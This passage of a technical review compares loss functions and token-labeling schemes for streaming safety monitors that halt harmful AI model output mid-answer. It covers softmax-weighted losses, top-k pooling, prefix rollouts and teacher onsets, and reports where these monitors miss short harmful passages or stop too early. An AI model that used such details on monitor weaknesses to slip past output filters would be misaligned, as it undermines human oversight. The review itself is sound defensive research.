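BCE is the binary cross-entropy and y is the response's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The weights are a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ determines how strongly they favour high scores. With a very small τ, almost all the weight goes to the highest score, while a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

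In the ten-token example without smoothing, an unsafe label gives each of the eight tokens at −4 a loss of 4.02 and each of the two at +3 a loss of 0.05. If all tokens count equally, the average loss is 3.22, and almost all of it comes from the harmless tokens. With softmax weighting, each token at +3 has about 1,100 times the weight of a token at −4, so the two harmful tokens get 99.6 per cent of the weight and the loss is 0.06. The detector can therefore give the harmless opening low scores while adding little to the loss.

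The next table adds the loss for the same logits when the response is labeled safe, which would make the two high scores false alarms. It also includes weights based on the logit's absolute value, an alternative that Cunningham and colleagues reject.

| Weighting | Loss with an unsafe label | Loss with a safe label |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 3.22 | 0.62 |
| Softmax of the logits | 0.06 | 3.04 |
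| Softmax of the logits' size | 3.68 | 0.27 |

When the weights are the softmax of the logits, low scores in an unsafe response add little to the loss, while high scores in a safe one add a lot. Weights based on the absolute size of the logits have the opposite effect, because they give a confident "harmless" score as much weight as a confident "harmful" one.

The same weights also stop the scores of a shared prefix from settling at 0.5. Suppose two responses share eight harmless tokens with a logit of 0. The unsafe response ends with two tokens at +3 and the safe one with two at −4. The prefix gets 17 per cent of the weight in the unsafe response but more than 99 per cent in the safe one, so training pushes its scores down about six times as strongly as it pushes them up. As the scores fall, the prefix gets even less weight in the unsafe response, and the upward push weakens.

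This calculation treats the weights as fixed numbers. Training software can also take into account that changing a logit changes the weights, in which case the slope of the loss at token s is

w_s · [σ(z_s) − y + (ℓ_s − L) / τ],

where ℓ_s is the token's own loss. For a harmless token in the unsafe ten-token example, the bracket is −0.98 + 3.96, or about 3. A positive slope means that training lowers the logit. The unsafe response would then push its own harmless opening towards "safe", because a higher score there would shift weight to a token with a large loss.

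McKenzie and colleagues had already used softmax weights in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) to combine scores into one prediction for a whole text. Cunningham and colleagues apply the weights to the losses instead, so each position keeps its own prediction, which a streaming detector needs.

### Why smoothing and weighting work together

Softmax weights also have a weakness, which is that the detector could learn to rely on one telltale word. Suppose one token in an unsafe 100-token response has a logit of +10 and the others have −4. That token gets nearly all the weight, and the loss is less than 0.001.

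Smoothing the logits during training prevents this. In the same response, a 16-token average that includes the high score is only −3.1, and the loss is about 3.7. The detector has to find evidence of harm in many neighbouring tokens to get a low loss. Cunningham and colleagues exclude positions before the 16th from the loss so that every average covers a full window. For a response shorter than 16 tokens, they average all its logits and make one prediction.

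Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on the linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4, keeping the refusal rate fixed. The probe trained with neither let through the most attacks. Each change alone reduced the number, and the two together reduced it most. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the blended version, both of which they trained on smoothed logits too. Weighting therefore provides a benefit that smoothing and the maximum together do not.

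Like the test of window sizes, however, this ablation did not take into account when the alarm went off, so a probe that learned to flag a suspicious opening would have done as well as one that flagged only the harmful content itself. The ablation shows that the two changes help a probe catch attacks at a fixed refusal rate, but not that they improve its timing.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had collected, and adding more did not improve it. Their labels were probabilities from a larger classifier, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

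### SingProbe's adaptive weights

*SingProbe Technical Report* objects to the softmax-weighted loss because a detector's scores are a poor guide to which tokens matter before the detector has learned anything. For example, if an untrained detector happens to give one token in a 100-token response a logit of 5 and all the others 0, that token gets 60 per cent of the weight without smoothing. If the response is unsafe, training then reinforces a score that was high only by chance.

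Smoothing greatly reduces the problem. With a 16-token window, the stray score raises 16 positions to 0.31. Together, those positions get 24 per cent of the weight, compared with 19 per cent if all positions counted equally.

Ant Group's researchers instead made the strength of the weighting depend on how much the scores differ. With p_t for the predicted probability at token t, their weights are

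w_t = exp(β · p_t / T) / Σ_s exp(β · p_s / T),

where T is a temperature. The factor β is the standard deviation of the probabilities in the current training batch, divided by a constant and capped at 1. When the detector gives every token a similar score, β is close to 0 and all tokens count almost equally. As the scores spread out, β rises and the high-scoring tokens gain weight.

The benefit of this loss depends heavily on choosing a low temperature T. The formula uses probabilities, which differ by at most 1, so the largest weight can be at most e^(1/T) times the smallest, or about 2.7 times at T = 1. At that temperature, even with β at its maximum, the loss in the unsafe ten-token example would be 2.47, not much better than the 3.22 from equal weights. At T = 0.1, the loss would be 0.05.

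SingProbe also learns to classify the user's intent and detect hallucinations, so its total loss is a weighted sum of the losses on three tasks. During training, it multiplies each task's weight by the ratio of that task's recent loss to the average of the three. If the recent losses were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the factors would be 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which increases the weight of the first task, where the detector is doing worst.

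### Harmless first, harmful last

*Kelp* takes a different approach, which builds in an assumption about the order of events. It assumes that an unsafe response starts out harmless, becomes harmful at some point and stays harmful from then on. Its loss has three parts:

- The anchors are ordinary cross-entropy on the first ten tokens, which always count as safe, and on the last ten, which take the response's label.
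- The total variation is the average size of the change in score from one token to the next. Penalizing it discourages scores that jump up and down.
- The monotonicity penalty applies whenever the harm score drops.

The text describes the third part as a penalty on drops in the harm score, but the printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would penalize rises.

The assumption makes sense for stopping an answer, because a response that has given dangerous instructions doesn't become safe by ending politely. But the anchors are wrong for a response that is harmful from its first sentence, and they conflict in short answers. In the twelve-token burglary answer, eight tokens are among the first ten and also the last ten, so the loss treats them as both safe and unsafe.

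The loss also doesn't indicate when the harm begins. Suppose the logits in a 100-token response jump once from −4 to +3. The total variation is 7/99, or about 0.07, whether the jump comes at token 20 or token 80, and there is no drop to penalize. Both versions satisfy the anchors equally well. The detector has to learn the timing by comparing different responses.

Alibaba's researchers tested the loss with and without Kelp's gated memory on Qwen3-8B's answers. The alternative was ordinary cross-entropy on the response label.

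| Detector and loss | WildGuard, Response F1 | WildGuard, Streaming F1 | S-Eval, Response F1 | S-Eval, Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, cross-entropy | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| No memory, Kelp's loss | 0.667 | 0.412 | 0.885 | 0.853 |
| Memory, cross-entropy | 0.843 | 0.509 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Memory, Kelp's loss | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

For the detector with memory, the loss raised Streaming F1 by 32 points on WildGuard but by only 2 on S-Eval. This is probably partly because false alarms reduce F1 much more on WildGuard, where 16 per cent of the test answers were unsafe, than on S-Eval, where 53 per cent were. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.28 on WildGuard and 0.70 on S-Eval.

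For a detector without memory, the loss lowered Streaming F1 on WildGuard from 0.498 to 0.412, probably because the last ten tokens of an unsafe response are often harmless in themselves. Such a detector may learn to flag closing remarks in general, including those of safe answers.

### The sixteen highest-scoring tokens

Softmax weights become less effective in long responses because many small weights can add up. Suppose an unsafe response has 2,000 tokens, two with a logit of +3 and the rest, all harmless, with a logit of −4. The harmless tokens together get 48 per cent of the weight, and the loss is 1.94, compared with 0.06 in the ten-token example.

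Top-k pooling avoids this by computing the loss only on the k highest-scoring tokens. If only the top 16 tokens in the 2,000-token response count, the loss falls to 0.07. In a safe response, the same rule concentrates training on the 16 tokens closest to causing a false alarm.

Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, combined this rule with softmax weights. They trained small probes on one layer of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, using a Chinese safety dataset. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B assigned one label to each response.

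The rule came from an automated search. A language model edited the training code, ran it and kept each change only if F1 improved on 2,000 validation responses. It kept 11 changes from 177 trials. Replacing the sliding window with the top 16 tokens raised F1 by 0.0076, one of the largest gains in the search. Token counts from 8 to 32 gave results within 0.002 of each other. The language model also tested focal loss and label smoothing, two standard changes to the loss, but neither helped.

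A gain of 0.0076 is small for this set-up. If half of the 2,000 validation responses were unsafe, it would amount to about 15 fewer errors. The search also scored all 177 trials on these same responses, so it may have favoured changes that happened to suit them.

Li and Xue retrained the final probe on about 600,000 responses, and it reached an F1 of 0.975. This figure measures agreement with the guard model, because the guard also supplied the validation labels. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless answer and the probe does the same, the answer counts as a correct detection.

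As an independent check, Li and Xue tested an earlier version of the probe on 1,000 English responses that people had labeled. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and its streaming counterpart both had an F1 of about 0.85. At its default threshold, the probe had an F1 of 0.50 and caught only 35 per cent of the unsafe responses. Its F1 rose to 0.795 after Li and Xue chose the best threshold for this task. The change of language probably accounts for part of the gap, but a probe trained on a guard's verdicts is unlikely to become more accurate than the guard. The probe does require much less computation, adding about 0.6 billion operations per request, while the guards added at least 1.3 trillion.

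Li and Xue also ran the earlier version, trained with a sliding window, while the model was writing. On the Chinese data, it stopped about 92 per cent of unsafe answers within the first fifth of their tokens. The data has no labels for where the harmful content begins, so these stops could be fast detections or premature ones. Checking every second token changed F1 by less than a point, but checking every hundredth token reduced recall to between 0.19 and 0.27, because the probe skipped short harmful passages. This is consistent with the idea behind top-k pooling that only a small part of an unsafe response shows that it is unsafe.

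### Isolated words and better targets

Top-k pooling has the opposite weakness to smoothing, because the 16 highest-scoring tokens don't have to be near each other. In a harmless article on toxicology, they could be 16 chemical names scattered over several pages. A detector that depends on such words will raise false alarms on expert discussions, the problem that He and colleagues found in existing probes.

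Segment-level coherence means that evidence of harm is consistent across a stretch of text. Averaging the token logits only partly tests for this, because four tokens at +12 and twelve at −2 have the same mean, 1.5, as sixteen tokens at 1.5. The first pattern could come from four technical terms in a harmless sentence, while the second suggests a passage that is suspicious throughout. Counting the tokens with positive logits would separate the two patterns, with four in the first and sixteen in the second. But strictly requiring many positive tokens could miss a harmful answer whose only dangerous content is one short detail.

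Developers can also change the labels during training. ShieldHead first gives every token the response's label, then revises the labels of individual tokens. When Alibaba's researchers reproduced it for *Kelp*, they kept the labels fixed for the first half of training so that the detector could learn something before the revisions began. Their version did poorly on WildGuard, with a Streaming F1 of 0.331, though this may be partly because ShieldHead has no memory.

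Wei and colleagues had more success refining the token targets for ADTGuard, which raised Streaming F1 far more than Response F1. The detector classified nearly as many finished responses correctly before the refinement, so the better targets mainly removed errors at earlier tokens.

### Comparing the losses

Most of these losses come with their own detector and training data, which makes published results hard to compare. Ant Group's researchers trained four versions of SingProbe on the hidden states of Ling-3.0-flash, changing only the training method. The table shows AUC averaged over FineHarm and two versions of the lab's own streaming benchmark, and F1 averaged over eight benchmarks of complete responses.

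| Loss | R-AUC | T-AUC | F1 on complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 0.9739 | 0.9228 | 0.8535 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.9875 | 0.9478 | 0.8652 |
| Kelp | 0.9912 | 0.9193 | 0.8630 |
| SingProbe | 0.9887 | 0.9481 | 0.8728 |

The clearest result is that the loss from Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses score-based weights, raised average T-AUC by 2.5 points over equal weights. The gain was 3.6 points on the smaller version of the lab's benchmark and 3.0 on the larger one, but only 0.9 on FineHarm. The lab built its benchmark to include long harmless openings before the harm, where copied labels hurt training most.

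Kelp's loss had the best R-AUC but the worst T-AUC, slightly below that of equal weights. One would expect this from a loss that requires a change from safe to unsafe but doesn't specify when it should happen. However, the comparison left out Kelp's gated memory, and in Alibaba's own tests the benefit of the loss depended strongly on that memory. The table may therefore understate how well the complete Kelp system performs.

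SingProbe's lead over Constitutional Classifiers++ in T-AUC is only 0.0003, far too small to show that adaptive weighting is better. SingProbe was ahead on the smaller version of the lab's benchmark, which has 210 responses, by 0.9599 to 0.9533. Constitutional Classifiers++ was ahead on the larger version, by 0.9344 to 0.9294, and on FineHarm, by 0.9557 to 0.9549. Ant Group's researchers also reproduced the rival methods, which may favor SingProbe because developers usually know best how to tune their own method. SingProbe's lead of 0.8 points in F1 on complete responses is larger, but F1 depends on each detector's threshold as well as on how well its scores separate safe from unsafe responses.

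The false-alarm test doesn't distinguish the methods either. Each of the four wrongly flagged about 0.01 per cent of responses to ordinary questions, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Harmless answers about poisons or explosives would be a harder test.

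## Training from labels on tokens and sentences

A detector trained on response labels must learn where the harm begins without being shown. Developers can instead label each sentence or token, but they seldom use human annotators for this because the work is slow and annotators often disagree about the exact word at which a response becomes harmful. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that built Qwen3Guard, says it had annotators mark sentences instead of tokens in its test data because of this disagreement. Most token labels for training therefore come from rules or other models, and each method relies on different assumptions about what harm looks like.

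### Correcting copied labels

The easiest way to label tokens is to give each one the response's label. The detector then corrects these token labels as it learns. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used this method in an early attempt to get token scores from a dialogue model's own hidden states.

ShieldHead keeps a prototype for each class, safe and unsafe. A prototype is a vector that represents a typical token of its class. During training, ShieldHead picks the tokens that the detector most confidently assigns to a class and moves that class's prototype slightly towards their hidden states. It then compares each token's hidden state with both prototypes, which gives a suggested label, s, between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). The token's current label, y, moves towards the suggestion:

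y′ = ρ · y + (1 − ρ) · s.

The value of ρ falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training, so the labels change slowly at first. Suppose the word "the" starts with a label of 1 because it appears in an unsafe response, and the prototypes give it a value of 0.2. One update would lower the label to 0.984 when ρ is 0.98, and to 0.6 when ρ is 0.5.

The method assumes that the detector's most confident predictions are right. If the detector wrongly learns that "Sure" signals harm, the unsafe prototype moves towards that word's hidden states, and similar harmless tokens keep their unsafe labels.

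Xuan and colleagues tested ShieldHead's token scores on only 30 prompt-response pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Two annotators labeled the 2,694 tokens and marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe. Using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, ShieldHead had an F1 of 84.7 per cent and an accuracy of 78.0 per cent. But 65 per cent of the tokens were unsafe, so a detector that flagged every token would have had an F1 of 78.6 per cent.

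### Harmful sentences and content words

Li and colleagues made FineHarm's labels without relying on the detector. They started with 43,628 responses that already had an overall label. Most came from the WildGuard dataset, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the others. They then labeled the words in three steps:

1. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
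2. The researchers drop any response whose sentence labels contradict its overall label. A harmful response needs at least one harmful sentence, and a benign one must have none.
3. A part-of-speech tagger finds the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) in each harmful sentence, and these become the harmful words. All other words count as benign.

This left about 29,000 responses. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46 per cent of the sentences and 33 per cent of the words are labelled harmful. The harmful words are spread fairly evenly through these responses, so a detector can't do well just by learning where they usually occur.

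In the burglary answer, this rule would mark "force", "back", "window" and "open" as harmful. It would mark "the" as safe, although it comes after the onset. A FineHarm label therefore records whether a word carries some of the harm, not whether the response has already become harmful.

The second step removed 9 per cent of the harmful responses but 45 per cent of the benign ones, probably because the labeling model was instructed to mark sensitive sentences as well as harmful ones. So many of the removed responses were probably harmless answers on sensitive subjects. A detector needs such examples to learn when alarming words are harmless.

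Li and colleagues compared their content-word labels with two alternatives, one of which uses likelihood differences. The researchers feed a harmful response to a safety-trained model and its uncensored counterpart, and label a token harmful if the two models' probabilities for it differ by a large margin (0.5 in this test). This method assumes that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of harmful words. However, safety training may also change the probability of a harmless opening such as "Sure", because a safety-trained model would start with a refusal.

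The other alternative is deletion, in which GPT-4o-mini removes as few words as possible to make a harmful response harmless, and the deleted words count as harmful. An example in GPT-4o-mini's instructions shortens "insurance fraud or property theft" to "insurance or property". Deletion would mark only "fraud" and "theft" as harmful, while the content-word rule would also mark "insurance" and "property" if the sentence were harmful.

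The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of their Streaming Content Monitor on each kind of label.

| Source of token labels | Macro F1 | Benign responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood differences | 89.9 | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Deletion | 92.8 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Content words | 97.9 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Content-word labels produced the best detector by a wide margin, but these scores measure how well it classified whole responses, not how accurate the labels are. Marking "insurance" as harmful is hard to defend as a description of the text, but it may help a detector by giving it more harmful examples to learn from. Li and colleagues inspected the likelihood and deletion labels by hand and found neither reliable enough. They also acknowledge that parts of speech can't capture every way a text can be harmful.

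### Training on tokens and responses together

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from FineHarm's token labels and response labels at the same time. During training, it has two classifiers that use the hidden states of the same Qwen2.5 model. The token scorer gives every token a score, and the holistic scorer uses the last token's hidden state to score the whole response. The total loss is

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic.

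The first two parts are ordinary cross-entropy on the token labels and the response labels. The numbers α and β set how much each part counts.

The third part is the consistency objective. It enforces the rule that if the holistic scorer judges a response harmful, at least one token should have a high score. With c for the response's score and m for the highest token score, it is

L_logic = −log(1 − c + c · m).

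If c is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising that token score to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05.

Li and colleagues also want every token in a benign response to have a low score, but the formula doesn't enforce this. If c is 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. The consistency objective can only raise token scores, so the loss on token labels has to lower them. This may explain why the monitor raised frequent false alarms when the researchers set α to 0, which removes that loss.

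When the consistency objective was removed, the share of harmful responses caught fell by 5 to 6 percentage points at all three model sizes. The share of benign responses wrongly flagged also fell for the smallest model, from 3.9 to 1.1 per cent, and for the largest, from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent, but it rose from 2.1 to 6.5 per cent for the middle one.

The joint training is also meant to help the monitor anticipate harm. Training on whole responses changes the hidden states that the token scorer reads, which may help the scorer recognize beginnings that tend to lead to harmful endings. Li and colleagues remove the holistic scorer after training, so the token scorer alone determines when to stop an answer.

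### Sampling continuations

Qwen trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on labels for prefixes. To decide which responses were controversial, the team trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and marked the responses on which the two disagreed. It then located the onset in each unsafe or controversial response as follows:

1. Cut the response after a given token and have several language models continue the prefix. Each continuation is called a rollout.
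2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard for complete texts, judge the prefix together with each continuation. If at least 85 per cent of these texts are unsafe or controversial, the prefix goes on to the next step.
3. Have a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge whether the prefix is unsafe as it stands, with instructions not to predict what follows.
4. Take the first prefix that passes both tests. Its last token and all later tokens get the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

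Qwen chose 85 per cent because that threshold agreed well with human judgements in pilot experiments.

The next table shows the procedure applied to some prefixes of the burglary answer, with invented results from 20 continuations of each. A prefix reaches the larger model only if at least 17 of its continuations are unsafe.

| Prefix ends with | Unsafe continuations | Larger model's judgement | Label |
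|---|---|---|---|
| "crime" | 4 of 20 | not needed | safe |
| "Still" | 17 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "force" | 18 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "back" | 20 of 20 | unsafe | unsafe |
| "window" | not needed | not needed | unsafe |

The continuations estimate how likely a response is to become unsafe, while the larger model judges whether it is already unsafe. At "Still", most continuations explain how to break in, but the user has not yet read anything harmful. If that token had an unsafe label, the detector would learn to stop answers because of what might follow. The label would also depend on which models wrote the continuations, since a model with strong safety training might usually return to condemning burglary, while one without it might usually give instructions.

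The continuations can correct mistakes by the larger model. For example, it might wrongly judge "To kill a" to be unsafe, but many continuations would describe how to close a frozen computer program, so the prefix would fail the 85 per cent test. If both models judged perfectly, the continuations would be unnecessary. Each completed text includes the prefix, so a prefix that is already unsafe makes every completion unsafe.

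Qwen does not report the number of continuations or the total compute, but the procedure clearly needs a lot of it. With ten continuations per prefix, labeling a 200-token response could take 2,000 continuations and 2,000 judgements by the guard. If each continuation had 100 tokens, the models would generate 200,000 tokens to label 200. Stopping at the onset saves compute when harm appears early. Testing only every tenth prefix would cut compute by about 90 per cent, but could place the onset up to nine tokens late.

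Training is simple once the labels exist. Qwen uses cross-entropy averaged equally over all tokens, which works here because harmless openings are labeled safe.

### Learning onsets from another detector

Zibakhsh and colleagues avoid the computation that sampling requires by using an already trained detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, as a teacher for their system, ToRA. The teacher reads each unsafe training response only once. ToRA learns onsets from the teacher's labels, where the onset is the first token of the earliest pair of neighbouring tokens labelled unsafe or controversial.

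ToRA's guard runs through the upper half of the writing model's layers, with small trainable corrections to some of the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, ToRA's version computes

y = Wx + s · B(Ax).

A reduces the input to eight numbers, B expands them to the size of the output, and s is a fixed scale. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, A and B together have 16,384 trainable parameters, compared with about a million in W. ToRA has 2.43 million trainable parameters in all. The writing model doesn't use the corrections, so its answers stay the same.

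For each training response, Zibakhsh and colleagues pick 128 random positions in addition to the last token. All 128 count as safe in a safe response. In an unsafe response, the positions before the teacher's onset count as safe and the rest as unsafe. Together, the 128 labels have the same weight in the loss as the label on the last token.

The teacher found an onset in 88.4% of the unsafe training responses. In the others, all 128 positions count as safe and only the last token keeps its unsafe label. If those responses are harmful, ToRA learns to give low scores to some harmful text, probably including the subtle cases the teacher missed.

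With a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms, a version trained only on last tokens caught 19.9 per cent of unsafe responses while reading them token by token. Adding the 128 positions within the response to the training raised this to 83.5 per cent. Both versions had an F1 of about 81.5 on complete responses, so testing only on complete responses would not have shown this difference.

The teacher's onsets mainly improved the timing. In a pilot without them, ToRA caught 85.0 per cent of unsafe responses, about as many as the full system, but the median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. Zibakhsh and colleagues don't explain how they labeled positions within responses in the pilot. If they gave every position its response's label, high scores on harmless openings could have forced them to use a higher threshold, which would explain the longer delay.

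The pilot used only one random seed, so its exact figures are uncertain, but a fivefold difference in delay is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The delay also depends on where human annotators marked the onset in the test data, so the result measures more than agreement with the teacher. Qwen produced both the teacher and the test data, so a detector that learned from the teacher may still have an advantage.

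### Learning to predict the rest of the response

*FreoStream* uses the later part of each training response differently. It starts from Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B and adds a verifier that predicts how an answer will continue before judging whether it is harmful.

To make the training data, the researchers cut responses at random points. GPT-4o read each prefix and wrote a short summary of what might come next, followed by an argument about whether the response was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation. The researchers discarded examples where the two didn't match or where the argument contradicted the known safety label. They trained the verifier on the remaining examples to write a prediction, an argument and a judgement.

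During a live answer, the verifier runs only when the streaming guard flags a token, so it can't catch harmful content that the guard misses. FreoStream stops the answer only if both judge it unsafe. The verifier runs alongside the guard and can write up to 1,024 tokens, so more of the answer may appear before the verifier decides.

FreoStream also retrains the streaming guard. It calculates two gradients, which are lists of proposed changes to the guard's weights. One, g_r, comes from the examples with predictions and arguments. The other, g_s, comes from token labels produced by the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. FreoStream keeps only the part of g_r that points along g_s:

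c = (g_r · g_s) / (g_s · g_s),

and adds it to g_s. The update is therefore (1 + c) · g_s, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the guard has only two weights, g_s is (1, 0) and g_r is (0.5, 2). Then c is 0.5 and the update is (1.5, 0). The prediction examples make this step larger but don't change its direction, unless c is below −1, when they reverse it. Most of what the guard learns must therefore come from the larger guard's token labels.

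The table shows results for GPT-4o's answers. The attack success rate is an average over four jailbreak methods, and the over-refusal rate is an average over four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. Both rates are based on GPT-5's judgments.

| Version | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Retrained guard, no verifier | 12.0% | 28.7% |
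| Original guard with verifier | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The verifier reduced over-refusal by more than 21 percentage points and let through only about half a percentage point more attacks. The predictions may not explain all of this improvement, because the verifier also writes an argument before it decides. Comparing it with a verifier that writes its argument from the prefix alone would show how much the predictions add.

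Retraining reduced attack success by about 5 points. The comparison doesn't include a guard retrained only on the token labels, so the reduction could come entirely from those labels.

### The dispute over token labels

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues against training on token labels. It describes the labels as expensive, and as subjective because whether a word is harmful can depend on text far away from it. A change in safety policy would also require new labels and new training. The paper's most serious objection is that detectors trained this way react to individual words instead of the meaning of the text. *FreoStream* gives an example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose", even though the text is about preventing one.

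Harm can also be compositional, arising from a combination of parts that are harmless on their own. One sentence in an answer might name a woman's workplace, a second might describe her route home, and a third might give the hours when she walks alone. Together, they could help a stalker. FineHarm's labels represent this poorly because they mark each sentence as either harmful or harmless and then treat all the content words in a harmful sentence alike. Labels on prefixes handle it better because a model that evaluates the whole prefix can place the onset of harm at the sentence that completes the combination.

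A detector trained on content-word labels can learn more than keywords if it sees enough harmless uses of the same words. A token's hidden state reflects its context, and a word labeled harmful in one response is labeled safe in a benign one. But FineHarm probably lost many of its best examples of harmless uses when Li and colleagues filtered out almost half of the benign responses.

The behavior of Li and colleagues' monitor doesn't settle whether it has learned more than keywords. It stops answers mostly at verbs and nouns, which they interpret as attention to harmful actions and their objects, but a monitor that had learned only keywords would do the same. In one of their examples, the monitor reacts to "However" just before an answer turns from condemning poaching to explaining it. This suggests that it has learned something about how responses develop, since the labels never mark conjunctions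 as harmful.

Fang and colleagues tested the timing of three detectors on 300 responses in which the harmful passages were easy to locate. Human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in each response. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to stop before the marked token. NExT-Guard, their own method, stopped at about the right positions overall.

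This shows that the two detectors often stopped too early, but not that token labels were the cause. The three detectors differ in their models, training data and thresholds, and a low threshold would also produce early alarms. The comparison is also between distributions of stopping positions, so a detector could match the distribution while stopping some answers too early and others too late.

NExT-Guard also relies on local evidence. To choose which features of a guard's hidden states to monitor, Fang and colleagues take each feature's highest value in a response. They justify this by saying that specific keywords or short phrases often trigger safety risks. They then calculate

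(average in unsafe responses − average in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

for each feature and typically keep the 32 with the highest results. This needs only response labels, but the guard itself, Qwen3Guard-Gen, learned from more than a million labeled examples.

NExT-Guard's reported accuracy is weak evidence against token labels. Its average F1 on three response benchmarks was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best detector trained on token labels. Almost all of that lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no other detector scored above 64. On BeaverTails, it scored 81.2, behind Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B at 84.6. The two scored almost the same on the third benchmark, Aegis 2.0.

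Token labels may not inevitably teach a model to react to keywords, since a larger model trained on them over-refuses less. In *FreoStream*'s tests with GPT-4o, the over-refusal rate was 28.4 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may be better at using context. But it also let through 24.0 per cent of attacks, compared with 17.2 per cent for the smaller one, so part of the difference may be that it flags less content overall.

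The best argument for token labels is that they improve the timing of alarms. Qwen found that Qwen3Guard-Stream first raised an alarm within the first harmful sentence in almost 86 per cent of responses where annotators agreed on which sentence that was. ToRA's pilot gives more direct evidence because it compares two versions of the same system. But token labels may not be essential, since SingProbe learned from response labels and matched the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model's T-AUC on FineHarm.

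The evidence from ToRA and NExT-Guard could also be compatible if training on onsets makes a detector respond sooner in general, which would reduce its delay after the onset but also cause more premature stops. At 5 per cent false alarms, the full version of ToRA raised an alarm in 83.6 per cent of unsafe responses, but only 75.6 per cent had their first alarm inside the harmful passage, so about one first alarm in ten came outside it. Zibakhsh and colleagues give no such figure for the pilot. If the pilot stopped fewer answers too early, some of the speed gained from the teacher's onsets came with more premature stops.

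## Early stopping against accuracy

The full version of ToRA may be fast partly because it sometimes stops prematurely. Every detector has a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy, because an engineer can always make it react sooner by lowering its threshold.

Lowering the threshold can make the first alarm in an answer earlier, never later, and can add an alarm to an answer that had none. Delays therefore shrink and the detector catches more harmful answers, but it also interrupts more harmless answers and stops more harmful ones before the harmful content begins. In the burglary answer, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 moved the stop from two tokens after that point to four tokens before it.

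A premature stop keeps the user from seeing the harmful part of an answer, but a detector that often stops before that part begins will probably also stop many harmless answers that begin the same way. At a premature stop, the detector has read only harmless text, and the model could have continued that text harmlessly in another run. Even after the openings that SingProbe scored highest, more than half of the continuations were safe.

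F1 for whole responses ignores when a detector stops them. Suppose three detectors each catch 90 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly stop 5 of 100 harmless ones. All three have an F1 of 0.92, even if one stops the harmful responses at the first word, another stops them two tokens after the harmful content begins, and the third stops them 200 tokens after it begins, when a user could already have read about 150 words of instructions.

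### The Streaming Content Monitor's 18 per cent

Two settings of the Streaming Content Monitor affect this trade-off: the score at which a token counts as harmful, and k, the number of harmful tokens that must appear before the monitor stops the answer. Li and colleagues found that as k increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. With FineHarm's mix of responses, this means the share of benign responses wrongly stopped fell from about 15 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while the share of harmful responses missed rose from about 1 to 9 per cent. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms would annoy users.

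A larger k must also delay the alarm, as smoothing does, but the comparison does not include stopping positions. Li and colleagues chose the settings with the best macro F1 for their main results, so timing played no part in the choice. The chosen k was 4 for all three sizes of the monitor.

With these settings, Li and colleagues' monitor had macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5 at its three sizes. The two smaller versions scored within 0.3 points of classifiers of the same size that read complete responses, and the largest scored almost 5 points higher than its counterpart. The monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 per cent of their tokens and more than 80 per cent within the first 30 per cent. On average, it stopped them after 18 per cent of their tokens.

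That summary is misleading because the 18 per cent applies only to harmful responses. The monitor must read a benign response to the end, without finding four harmful tokens, to classify it correctly. If it had to classify every response at the 30 per cent mark, it would have caught just over 80 per cent of the harmful ones, compared with the 95 to 98 per cent it caught by reading further.

The figure is also a poor measure of speed unless one knows where the harm begins. A stop at 18 per cent is late if most responses become harmful in their first sentence, but premature if most become harmful halfway through.

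FineHarm's statistics suggest that many of its responses become harmful very early. Harmful responses to harmful prompts average 416 words and 21 sentences, and 46 per cent of those sentences are harmful. The harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, so about 46 per cent of the text in the first tenth should belong to harmful sentences. At least that share of responses, weighted by length, must then contain harm in their first tenth. The true share is probably higher, because some responses will have both a harmless and a harmful sentence there.

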